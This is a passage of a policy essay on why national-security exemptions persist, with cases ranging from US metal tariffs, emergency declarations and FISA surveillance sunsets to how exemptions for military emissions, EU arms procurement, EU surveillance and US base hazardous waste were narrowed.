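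The United States has lifted parts of its metal tariffs. In 2019 it removed them for Canada and Mexico, partly to win support in Congress for a new trade agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Other countries later received exemptions or quotas. Trump ended the country exemptions in March 2025, then doubled the rate to 50 percent in June. In August 2025 the Commerce Department added more than 400 product codes to the tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum*. In April 2026 Trump dropped the duties on hundreds of products that contain little metal. Four months later, the department was considering tariffs on 14 more types of product, including brass instruments and fire extinguishers (설, 2026, *트럼프, 금속 파생 제품까지 관세 확대⋯14개 품목 추가 검토*).

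Older security restrictions did end. In 1959 President Eisenhower set oil import quotas under an earlier version of the law, and President Nixon abolished them in 1973, when the United States needed more foreign oil. The machine tool limits were agreements by exporting countries to restrict their own sales. Governments banned such agreements in the 1994 WTO agreement on safeguards (temporary import barriers allowed under GATT Article XIX) and phased them out.

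American courts are unlikely to end the current tariffs. In his CSIS column *Section 232 Explained*, the trade specialist William Reinsch writes that kitchen cabinets "don't pass the laugh test" as a security concern. He still expects Section 232 tariffs to be the hardest of Trump's tariffs to defeat, because the law is broad and judges are reluctant to second-guess a president on security. Congress can formally disapprove of presidential action under Section 232 only when the action concerns oil.

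### The 2026 proposal to end review

On 23 March 2026, three days before a WTO ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States asked members to adopt its reading of the security exceptions. Its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) calls for an official interpretation under which each member decides for itself both whether a measure is necessary and whether one of the headings applies. A panel would only "note the invocation", so in the chip example it could not take even the first step.

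The paper argues that litigation over security is futile, because no government will obey a trade panel's order to withdraw a measure it considers essential. The American response to the steel ruling supports this. But Sweden ended most of its footwear quotas after other governments questioned them, so scrutiny may sometimes help even when nobody can enforce a ruling. The paper also says the American position is more than seventy years old. This is hard to accept for the original text, because the 1947 negotiating record shows that the Americans who wrote it described the exception as limited.

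The Biden administration had proposed a similar interpretation in December 2024, but it said that a country harmed by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint, which asks for compensation for lost trade benefits without claiming that anyone broke a rule. The state imposing the measure could keep it but might have to offer something in return. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, this would attach a penalty to using the exception. The 2026 paper does not mention the remedy, and the IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the offer still stands. Without the remedy, a state would face no WTO penalty for using the exception.

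Members disagreed about security claims before the conference began. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) reported that China and the African Group wanted the WTO to regulate these claims more strictly, while Britain looked for a solution acceptable to everyone. AFP's *US in the spotlight at WTO meet* (2026) reported that other countries found the American idea of security too vague, especially as a justification for tariffs.

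The conference adopted neither the proposal nor any other reform. Talks collapsed over customs duties on digital trade, and the connection between trade and security "barely featured" (Spisak, 2026, *WTO reform after Yaoundé*). Ministers therefore neither accepted nor formally rejected the American interpretation. It was still under discussion in July, when an official called it "a seemingly dangerous change" (quoted in Kanth, 2026, *WTO*). The WTO's General Council, where member governments meet between conferences, also ended its October meeting without decisions on reform (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

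Under WTO rules, three quarters of the members could adopt an interpretation by vote, but in practice members decide by consensus. With China opposed, the proposal has little chance. For now, the United States would lose little if it failed, because it can already prevent any adverse ruling from taking effect.

### Why the restraint ended

One explanation is that the clause was always open to abuse. The 1949 warning, Sweden's quotas and the chairman's remark that only the members' spirit could prevent abuse all support this. But the text was the same in 1975 and 2018, so it cannot by itself explain why use of the clause rose so sharply when it did.

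The other explanation is that rivalry removed the restraint. This fits the chip controls well, but the clause was seldom in dispute during the Cold War, when rivalry was also intense. That is probably because the Soviet Union never joined the GATT, so Western governments could restrict trade with it without needing an exception. The first dispute involved Czechoslovakia, which was a member. China joined the WTO in 2001 and Russia in 2012, which brought the main rivals under the same trade rules.

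Rivalry with China explains the metal tariffs less well, because China ships little steel or aluminium directly to the United States. Canada was the largest supplier of both in 2024. Rivalry also doesn't explain why poorer countries cite security when they regulate cocoa beans. Ordinary protectionism seems a better explanation for many of these measures, though competition with China has made it easier to win domestic support for security arguments.

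American steel policy suggests why protection took this form. The 2002 steel tariffs, which relied on the GATT's escape clause, ended after 21 months and a defeat at the WTO. In 2018 the United States protected the same industry under a security claim, and those tariffs are still in force. The two cases differ in other ways, most importantly that the Appellate Body was still hearing appeals in 2003. But a government choosing between the two routes today would face a time limit and conditions under the escape clause. The security exception has no time limit, and its conditions cannot be enforced through the WTO while the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals.

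## Whether temporary security measures become permanent

It is too early to tell whether most American security tariffs will last. Emergency powers and surveillance laws are a better test of the common claim that temporary security measures become permanent, because they have a longer history and governments usually record when each began and when it was due to end.

### Routine renewal

Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948, when it was founded during a war, and has extended it ever since. Parliament must regularly vote on the extension, a requirement meant to make members reconsider, but Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* describes how the vote became routine. Some rules are valid only while the emergency lasts, so ending it would cancel them all at once, including some that have little to do with security.

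The United States tried to keep emergency powers from becoming permanent with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Four emergencies were still in force at the time, the oldest from 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress can end it sooner (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026).

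President Carter declared an emergency in November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025). A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, but the government continued the emergency after publishing the notice.

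Congress has seldom used its power to end national emergencies. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the votes to override him (The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*). Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023.

### What the American list shows

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 emergencies up to 24 June 2026. Going by its notes on each one, 47 were in force, 34 had ended and four had apparently lapsed because nobody renewed them. The status of the other six is unclear.

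| Age in June 2026 | Emergencies in force | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | 12 | Iran (1979), the September 11 attacks (2001) |
| 10 to 20 years | 12 | North Korea (2008), cyberattacks (2015) |
| 5 to 10 years | 10 | Hong Kong (2020), Chinese military companies (2020) |
| Less than 5 years | 13 | American investment in sensitive technology abroad (2023), energy (2025) |

The median age of these emergencies is just over 11 years. Their number has also grown, from 30 in February 2019, according to a Congressional Research Service figure cited in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019). Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025). President Trump declared 11 in little more than the first year of his second term.

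These numbers are a poor measure of how much power presidents are using. More than 40 of the 47 rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president freeze assets and block transactions. Many are sanctions programmes aimed at a limited group of people, such as those the United States blames for conflict in the Central African Republic, and most Americans would never notice them. Others matter a great deal, such as the Iran sanctions, which affect a whole economy, and the emergency declared after September 11, which allows the president to call up military reservists.

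An emergency declaration can also stay in force after most of its provisions end. In 2014 President Obama ended the main provisions of an emergency declared in 2003 to protect Iraqi funds but left the emergency in place. President Trump renewed it in May 2026.

A list of the security measures in force today overstates how long such measures usually last. Suppose a government adopts ten measures every year, of which nine last one year and one lasts thirty. After thirty years it has 39 measures in force, and 30 of them are long-lived, although only one in ten of the measures it adopted lasts more than a year.

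Following every emergency declared in a given period gives a fairer picture. By late June 2006, presidents had declared 41 emergencies under the Act. Twenty years later, 12 were still in force, 28 had ended and one had apparently lapsed. At least seven of the 28 ended only because another emergency replaced or absorbed them. About half of the 41 therefore ended without a direct successor, including the emergencies over South Africa, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire. An emergency declared under the Act may well last for decades, but that is far from certain.

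### Transfer into ordinary law

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. It was supposed to last 12 days but lasted two years. Just before it expired, parliament wrote several emergency powers into ordinary law, including powers to restrict individuals' movements, close places of worship and set up security perimeters. Johnson calls this ending the emergency "in form rather than substance".

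The 2017 statute was also temporary at first. Its main powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021. They are weaker than the emergency versions in some ways. For example, police now need a judge's approval to search a home.

A defender of the French approach could say that if a power is useful, it is better to put it in a statute that parliament has debated than in an emergency decree. Much then depends on how strictly courts review its use. Johnson cites an analysis of French decisions in which judges often applied a lower standard of review than the country's highest administrative court had called for.

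Turkey did the same thing less openly. It lifted the state of emergency in its Kurdish southeast in 2002, but from 2007 the army used a 1981 law to create "temporary security zones" there, with powers close to martial law, according to Verfassungsblog's *On 9/11 and three natures of a permanent state of emergency* (2022). A researcher who counted only formal states of emergency would conclude that both countries had returned to normal.

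### Agencies that depend on the power

The American system for licensing sensitive exports was once based on a temporary law, the Export Administration Act. When that law expired in August 2001, President Bush declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force. The emergency remained the legal basis for licensing until 2018, when Congress passed an export-control law with no expiry date. The 2001 emergency is still in effect, and the same regulations now include the controls on AI chips for China.

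Without the emergency, the government would have had much less authority to stop a company from selling missile parts, which hardly anyone wanted, so officials protecting their jobs are probably not the whole explanation. Once an agency relies on a temporary power to provide a necessary service, the power has to be replaced before it can be ended, and Congress took 17 years to replace this one.

Intelligence agencies make a similar argument about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. The government says more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on information collected this way, a figure quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

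Dependence can also be a matter of habit. *The Hemisphere of Exceptions* (Tobin, 2026) describes Latin American and Caribbean governments that sent soldiers to help the police for a short time and ended up keeping them there. Jamaica has reimposed states of emergency in the same areas year after year, under different governments. These cases are good evidence that institutions adapt to a power, but weaker evidence that agencies fight to keep it to protect their budgets.

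### Secrecy and blame

If a security measure doesn't work, the people who could end it may not find out. From 2006 the National Security Agency used Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law passed after September 11, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. Officials defended it by saying that, together with surveillance under Section 702, it had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or related activities. In January 2014 an independent government board with access to the secret files reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress had renewed Section 215 several times by then.

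The same difficulty came up in the 2026 debate over Section 702. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics could not agree on what the published numbers meant. Senator Ron Wyden said that the surveillance court had found "major compliance problems" in March (CyberScoop), but the court's opinion was still secret when the law expired in June. Secrecy can also hide successes, since an agency may be unable to describe its best cases. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to end a measure without the evidence they need to judge it.

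Politicians also risk more by ending a measure than by keeping it. They may be blamed if an attack soon follows, but will probably never hear about a useless measure they kept. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said that the lapse of Section 702 was clearly not a "horrific risk", but he still thought it "irresponsible to accept any risk in this area" if Congress could avoid it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out ending any measure that helps at all, whatever its drawbacks.

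Governments can cite either falling or rising violence as a reason to continue emergency measures, so a change in the level of violence may not bring them to an end. El Salvador has kept its state of emergency since March 2022, even as its murder rate fell dramatically. Ecuador declared a new one in October 2025, during a security crisis with rising killings.

### Evidence from many countries

Most research on emergency powers concerns one country at a time, but *State of Emergency*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, covers many. It finds that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, and that 99 were in one at once in May 2020, during the pandemic.

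They also examined how long countries took to return to pre-emergency conditions, for instance in civil liberties. The return took longer where the constitution gave the executive substantially more extra power. This fits the idea that governments hold on to powers in proportion to their value. Alternatively, countries with more serious problems might both write stronger emergency provisions and recover more slowly.

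The book covers constitutional provisions but not ordinary statutes, because legislators can change statutes quickly. France declared its 2015 state of emergency under a 1955 statute, and every emergency on the American list was also declared under a statute. The finding therefore supports the general claim but doesn't directly cover some of the claim's best-known examples.

Johnson thinks constitutions regulate the start of an emergency much more carefully than its end, and offers Germany as a partial counterexample. German law recognises four kinds of emergency, with legislative approval and time limits. But Germany has never declared a state of defence, the most far-reaching kind, so nobody knows whether its rules for ending one would work.

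### What sunset clauses did to American surveillance

A sunset clause shifts the burden to supporters of a power, who must win a vote to keep it. Sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended them briefly and in 2006 made 14 of them permanent.

Section 215 was one of the two that kept an expiry date. Besides phone records, it let the FBI demand business records and other items for intelligence investigations. Congress renewed it repeatedly, and in 2015 used the deadline to end the bulk collection of phone records. It expired again in March 2020, 18 years after it was enacted. The House and Senate had passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a final bill. The FBI could still use the old power in investigations that had begun before the lapse. For new ones,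 it had to use a narrower power from 1998, which covers businesses such as hotels and car-rental firms.

Section 702 dates from 2008, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, including one that wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law. These searches were what worried Congress most, and by the FBI's count they fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But the number of foreign targets grew from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

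In April 2026 Congress passed two short extensions of Section 702, the second for 45 days (The Washington Times, 2026). The law expired on 12 June, the first time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed a deadline to renew it (States Newsroom, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, 2026). Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

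The surveillance continued because the surveillance court had approved a year of collection on 17 March, and the law keeps such approvals valid until they expire. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. Yahoo tested an earlier version of this rule in 2008 by refusing an order after the law behind it had lapsed. The court made the company comply, and Congress later strengthened the rule, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Once the current approval expires, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

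Because of this delay, members of Congress could let the law expire without immediately ending any surveillance, so the lapse is a weaker test of their political courage than it looks. Two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, also asked the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap, as one did for export controls in 2001.

In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would put lives at risk. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress took over. More than 25 civil society groups objected and called for a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, favoured acting quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence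 Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The law remained expired in early December.

| Power | First expiry without a full renewal | What followed | Did the activity stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Act | Several lapses, the last in 2001 | Emergency powers, then a permanent law in 2018 | No |
| Section 215 | Brief lapse in 2015, final lapse in 2020 | Return to a narrower power | Partly, and gradually |
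| French security powers of 2017 | None | Permanent in 2021 | No |
| Section 702 | June 2026 | Talks on restoring it | Not before March 2027 |

Sunset clauses were better at forcing changes than at ending powers. Himes's worry suggests that this is because critics can block the renewal of an expiring law until they get something in return, whereas they would need a majority of their own to change a permanent one. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) similarly describes the deadline as an opportunity for Congress to oversee the programme.

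### The ruling on emergency tariffs

Courts can also end a measure. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, including a baseline of 10 percent on imports from all trading partners and up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

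President Trump ended the tariffs the same day, but on 24 March he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. This is the reverse of what happened in France, where the emergency ended and its powers survived. Emergencies and the powers used under them therefore need to be counted separately.

The tariffs lasted about a year, far less than most sanctions. Importers were paying large sums under them and could sue in American courts. A foreign official whose assets the United States has frozen has a harder time winning in court. The ruling also depended on the wording of one statute, so it does not affect the Section 232 tariffs, which rest on another.

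### Do security measures last longer than others?

If legal provisions of every kind tend to persist, the persistence of security measures is weak evidence that security is the cause. Most laws have no end date and stay in force until repealed. Temporary laws unrelated to security can also last. In 1981 Congress created a tax credit for business research that was supposed to run for a few years. It extended the credit more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015, although legislators had no reason to fear being blamed for an attack if it expired.

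Studies of government agencies show how much the choice of sample matters. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973, which made agencies look nearly permanent. David Lewis later followed agencies created after 1946 and found that 62 percent no longer existed by 1997. Kaufman started with agencies that had already survived for a while, so his sample missed many short-lived ones, as does a list of emergencies still in force.

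To test this properly, researchers would list every temporary measure that a legislature adopted over some period, on security and on other subjects, and record when each one ended. They would count powers moved into ordinary law as having survived. They would also need to look for measures that lapsed quietly, which are studied less. Israel's emergency is a standard example in this literature, but few people remember that the United States declared an emergency over swine flu in 2009 and apparently let it expire.

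The American list allows a crude version of the test, because every emergency on it follows the same renewal rule. The three emergencies that concerned a disease or a natural disaster were Hurricane Katrina, swine flu and COVID-19, which lasted about two months, one year and three years respectively. Of the 40 other emergencies declared before late June 2006, 28 lasted more than four years. This difference fits the common claim, but three cases are very few. Some of the other emergencies may also have lasted longer simply because the disputes behind them did, since a hostile government can stay in power for decades after a hurricane would have passed.

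Routine renewal and agencies that depend on a temporary measure could keep a tax credit or a farm subsidy going just as well as a security measure. Secrecy and the fear of blame for an attack are more specific to security, so they are the likelier reasons if security measures do last longer than other temporary measures.

### From domestic law to treaties

Evidence about domestic measures applies most directly to the measures that states take under treaty exemptions, because those are domestic too. When a government defends a tariff or an export ban under a security exception, there are still officials who administer it, companies that have adjusted to it and politicians who would have to justify ending it.

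Evidence about domestic security powers is less useful for predicting how long treaty exemptions last. A legislature can repeal a statute by majority vote, but changing a treaty usually takes the consent of most or all of its parties, so an exemption may stay in a treaty for fifty years whether or not anyone uses it. Treaty partners can also resist in ways that the targets of domestic powers often cannot, such as by retaliating or refusing the next agreement.

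Exclusions like the one in the EU AI Act fit the domestic pattern least well. Somebody must renew an emergency by a set date, even if only by publishing a notice. An intelligence service can use AI outside the Act without declaring or renewing anything, so a legislature never has to decide whether to continue the exclusion. Judging by the surveillance laws, adding a review date would probably not end such an exclusion, but it would give critics something to bargain with.

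Rivalry would make that bargaining harder. The emergencies that ended and were not replaced often concerned countries whose own politics had changed, such as South Africa. A government asked to give up an exemption for military AI would face a competitor that still had one, and domestic opponents could blame the government for any lead the competitor gained.

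## How security exemptions have been narrowed or ended

Courts, legislatures and treaty negotiators have narrowed several security exemptions since 1990, sometimes against strong resistance from the agencies that benefited. Examples include the 2021 vote on chemicals for policing and changes to exemptions covering military greenhouse gas emissions, arms purchases in the European Union, surveillance through phone and internet companies, and hazardous waste at American bases. Practice often changed much less than the written rules, and governments have sometimes regained part of an exemption they had lost.

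### Military emissions

Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries accepted limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The US Defense Department wanted the treaty to exempt all military operations and training. According to *Climate Treaty* (1997), an internal American memo written shortly before the Kyoto conference, no other agency or White House office supported this. The State Department did not want to propose any security exemption there, because it thought a failed attempt would do more political damage at home than not trying.

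The Pentagon fell back on narrower requests. It asked for an exemption for bunker fuel, which ships and aircraft use on international journeys, and another for multilateral operations, in which it included all overseas training. It also wanted a promise that any American climate programme would exempt domestic operations and training.

The conference granted part of this. Countries leave bunker fuel and multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of their national totals, but are supposed to report both separately. The bunker fuel rule also covers civilian airlines and shipping. According to *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), another internal paper, military operations and training inside the United States would still have counted towards the American total. Military buildings and ordinary vehicles, which produced 42 percent of the department's emissions, would have counted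 too.

Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive argues, in a passage quoted in *National security and climate change* (2022), that declassified papers show the Kyoto Protocol's exemption for armed forces was smaller than journalists have often described.

The Pentagon then secured in domestic policy much of what it had failed to get internationally. In March 1998 Steinberg, Stern and colleagues (1998), in *Climate Change Military*, told President Clinton that the department was "reasonably satisfied" with Kyoto, but that Republicans were accusing him of weakening the armed forces. They recommended that he oppose emissions limits on military operations and training, which produced 0.8 percent of American carbon emissions. By November the administration had decided that domestic climate measures must not impair operations or training. The decision had little practical effect, since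 the United States never ratified Kyoto or adopted a national limit on emissions.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no automatic military exemption, but it doesn't oblige countries to cut military emissions. American officials said privately that the agreement left each country to choose which sectors would make cuts, according to The New Republic's *The U.S. Military Loses Its Emissions Exemption in the Paris Climate Deal*. Reporting remained voluntary, according to The Conversation. Kyoto's two exclusions also remain in the accounting rules. Countries may list bunker fuel and multilateral operations separately, but these still don't count towards national totals, according to *View your government’s military emissions data*.

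Few countries report their military emissions clearly. *Accounting for the Uncounted* (Kinney, Weir and colleagues, 2025) rated only six countries' data as "fair": Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Hungary, Norway and Slovakia. Britain and France scored "poor" because they didn't separate different kinds of military fuel use, and Japan, Poland and Türkiye gave no military figures. The briefing estimates that armed forces and their suppliers cause about 5.5 percent of the world's emissions. The estimate uses 2019 data and is rough, partly because so many governments don't report.

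The three largest military spenders disclose very little about their military emissions. Alexander reports in *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse* that the United States submitted no emissions inventory in 2025 and that China's latest one contained no military emissions. Russia combines military emissions with those of other government agencies. Its figure fell to 15 million tonnes for 2022, the year it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and rose to 42 million for 2023. These figures probably reflect Russia's accounting more than its army's actual emissions.

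CEOBS's *Militaries and conflict* (2026) found that no government's national climate plan explicitly commits it to cutting military emissions. CEOBS, a British research group, campaigns for better reporting, so its ratings reflect its own standards, but anyone can check that the data are missing. The issue isn't becoming more prominent either, as CEOBS's *COP31* (2026) reports that Türkiye and Australia, co-hosts of the November 2026 climate conference, chose not to hold a day on peace, although the 2023 and 2024 conferences had each held one.

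### Arms purchases in the EU

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state take the measures it "considers necessary" to protect essential security interests connected with making or trading arms, a phrase also used in the GATT's security exception. Article 346 applies only to products on a list that member governments drew up in 1958, which includes rifles, bombs, warships and military aircraft. The measures must not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. Changing the list requires a unanimous vote.

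A defence ministry can't use Article 346 to buy office furniture from a favoured company. It may be able to use it for missiles, but only if advertising the contract across the EU would endanger its security. For decades governments ignored this condition and exempted military purchases almost automatically.

The EU's Court of Justice has required states to justify security exemptions. In 1999 it ruled against Spain, which had exempted arms imports from value added tax without showing that its security required this. In 2008 it ruled against Italy for buying Agusta helicopters without competitive bidding, since civilian services such as the fire brigade also used them. In 2009 Germany, Italy and several other countries lost cases over unpaid customs duties on military imports. The court is stricter than the WTO panel in the Russian transit case, which let the state alone decide what was necessary.

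In 2009 the EU adopted a directive on defence procurement, partly to reduce the use of the Article 346 exemption, according to *Transparency in Defence Procurement Without Competition*. Governments had been able to argue that ordinary procurement rules were too open for weapons. The European Commission explains that the new rules let governments negotiate with bidders after publishing a notice, and demand guarantees that a supplier will protect secrets and deliver during a crisis.

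Most defence buying stayed closed anyway. Santopinto (2026), in *Towards the Reform of Directive 2009/81/EC on Defence Procurement*, cites figures from *EU Defence Package* (2020), a study by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). Governments published about 8.5 percent of defence contracts in the EU's tender database from 2011 to 2015, and 11.71 percent on average from 2016 to 2018. In June 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, estimated that around 80 percent of defence procurement still went directly to a chosen supplier. Governments also publish contracts they awarded without competition, so these figures don't show that openness rose from about 12 to 20 percent.

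Santopinto partly blames weak enforcement. The Commission started only a few cases against governments under the directive and never pursued one to the end. Companies seldom sued either, perhaps because they feared losing a defence ministry as a customer.

The directive also exempts sales from one government to another, and member states regularly bought American weapons this way. In 2016 the Commission advised them to check first whether European companies could compete. The advice wasn't binding, and governments largely ignored it. A ministry that can't justify using Article 346 may therefore still avoid a competition by buying from another government.

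The EU is now loosening the directive itself. In June 2025 the Commission proposed temporarily letting governments make more joint purchases without first publishing a notice. Parliament approved the package on 16 September 2026, according to Großwald's *European Parliament Adopts the Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2026), and the Council of the EU announced the package's final adoption on 9 October in *Simplification* (2026). Parliament had wanted to reserve some of the simpler procedures for European equipment, but most governments refused.

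A larger reform was due on 9 December, according to the Russian state news agency Prime, which cited European media. Prime later reported that the Commission had postponed it because of disagreement over whether to favour European arms makers.

### Surveillance through private companies

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on two sets of surveillance cases, named after the campaign groups that brought them. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let the government make phone and internet companies hand communications data to its intelligence agencies in bulk. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that required companies to store such data. Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

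The court based its answer on who handles the data. If an intelligence agency taps a cable with its own equipment, only national law and human rights treaties apply. If the state orders a phone company to store or hand over its customers' records, EU law applies too, because it governs how the company handles those records. Verfassungsblog summarises this as limiting the exemption to purely governmental practices.

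The judges ruled out indiscriminate bulk transfers of the British kind. Governments had claimed a scope exclusion, but the judges gave them something closer to an escape clause. Governments may make companies store everyone's data only during a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

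France kept its data storage with some changes. In April 2021 its highest administrative court accepted that the country faced a serious threat, but told the government to reassess the threat regularly. That October the government ordered companies to store the data for one year, and it renewed the order in 2022 and 2023. It now has to justify each renewal. Belgium's constitutional court struck down the country's storage law in 2021, and parliament replaced it with one that partly targets particular areas, such as those with higher rates of serious crime. Britain left the EU court's jurisdiction at the end of 2020, and its current law still allows bulk collection with a judicial commissioner's approval.

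Governments also tried to write the exemption back into EU law. In February 2021, four months after the rulings, the Council proposed wording for a draft ePrivacy Regulation that would have excluded national-security work by both public bodies and private companies. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the draft, so that change never took effect. But the AI Act now contains nearly the same wording, and its exclusion applies whatever type of organisation does the work.

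Verfassungsblog argues that this wording conflicts with the 2020 rulings, which it says rank above the Act. Governments could answer that the judges were interpreting a different law, and that legislators may decide what a new one covers.

Even if the wording stands, it doesn't cancel the 2020 judgments. If the French analyst uses a Mistral model to search phone records that a company had to store, EU law still governs how the company stored and released them.

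### Hazardous waste at American bases

A 1976 law required American federal agencies to follow the same hazardous waste rules as private companies, but the agencies denied that states could fine them for past violations. In April 1992 the Supreme Court agreed with the agencies in a case about a uranium-processing plant in Ohio. Less than six months later, Congress overrode the ruling with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states and the Environmental Protection Agency fine federal sites.

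The immunity from fines protected every federal agency, so it was not purely a security exemption. But military bases and nuclear weapons plants were among the most polluted federal sites, so the Defense and Energy departments had the most to lose. The Act let states fine federal agencies. It is harder to say how much cleaner it made the bases, because the government was also closing bases and spending more on cleanup in the same years.

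The 1992 Act left a separate exemption in place. A president can exempt a site from the waste rules for a year at a time if doing so is in the "paramount interest" of the United States. President Clinton did this in 1995 for a secret air force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, often called Area 51, to protect classified information. Former workers had sued, alleging that the site burned toxic waste in open pits. Later presidents renewed the exemption.

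From 2002, the Pentagon asked Congress for relief from several environmental laws, arguing that they interfered with training. Congress loosened the rules on migratory birds, endangered species and marine mammals, but repeatedly refused to loosen those on air pollution and hazardous waste. State officials, who enforce many of the air and waste rules, had lobbied against loosening them.

*On Environmental Law, Climate Change, & National Security Law* (Nevitt, 2020) describes the many security exemptions that remain in American environmental laws. One in the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt factories and power stations from limits on toxic pollutants if this serves national security and the technology to comply is unavailable. In 2025 President Trump used it to give coal-fired power stations two more years to meet stricter limits. Narrowing the military's protection from fines did not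 stop a president from using a different exemption for civilian industry.

### What made narrowing possible

| Case | Change in the text | Change in practice | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military emissions | No automatic exemption since 2015 | Little; reporting is still poor | No commitments to cut in national plans |
| EU arms purchases | Court rulings, then the 2009 directive | Small; most contracts are still closed | Looser rules adopted in 2026 |
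| EU surveillance | Duties on companies under EU law since 2020 | Mixed; France renews its order, Belgium changed its law | Broad exclusion in the AI Act |
| American military waste | Fines allowed since 1992 | States can penalise bases | Requests for new exemptions, mostly refused for air and waste |

Four conditions recur in these cases: an independent court with jurisdiction, a domestic group that gains from narrowing the exemption, little secrecy, and reduced rivalry. The evidence for them is limited because the text changed in all four cases. Studying exemptions that survived every challenge would be a better test, since some may have met the same conditions.

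The contrast between Article 346 and the GATT's security exception is the best evidence that courts matter. Both let a state do what it "considers necessary", but EU governments have to prove their case before a court whose rulings they can't block. Still, a court isn't essential. Congress narrowed the waste immunity after the agencies had won in court, and the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention narrowed their policing exemption by a vote. A court also isn't enough by itself. In defence procurement, hardly anyone sues, so judges rarely get the chance to enforce the rules.

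The campaign groups that challenged European surveillance had a clear reason to sue, and American states wanted to punish polluters on their territory. The exemption for military emissions has no comparable opponent. In 1998 Clinton's advisers expected companies to complain about having to make the military's share of emissions cuts, but thought the complaints would be manageable because the share was so small. Small European arms makers could gain from open contracts, but the large contractors and their governments have more influence and often prefer closed ones.

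Groom Lake is a good test of whether secrecy helps an exemption last, because ordinary bases come under the same waste law and defence department. States can fine those bases, while the secret site kept its exemption. Surveillance is among the most secret things governments do, but the British government had publicly acknowledged its bulk collection in 2015, five years before the ruling, which makes the case a weak counterexample. Secrecy explains less about military emissions. As Kinney and colleagues note, campaigners point out that governments already publish military spending and purchases, which may be more sensitive than fuel totals.

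The evidence on rivalry is the most mixed. The waste law, Kyoto and the defence directive all date from calmer years, and Santopinto describes the Europe of 2009 as a "pacified continent" that did not doubt American protection. EU members raised their defence spending by 79 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU's ability to respond to a foreign invasion by 2030*, and they now want to buy weapons faster, which fits the recent loosening. But governments were already ignoring the directive in 2011, three years before Russia seized Crimea, so rivalry can't explain its early failure.

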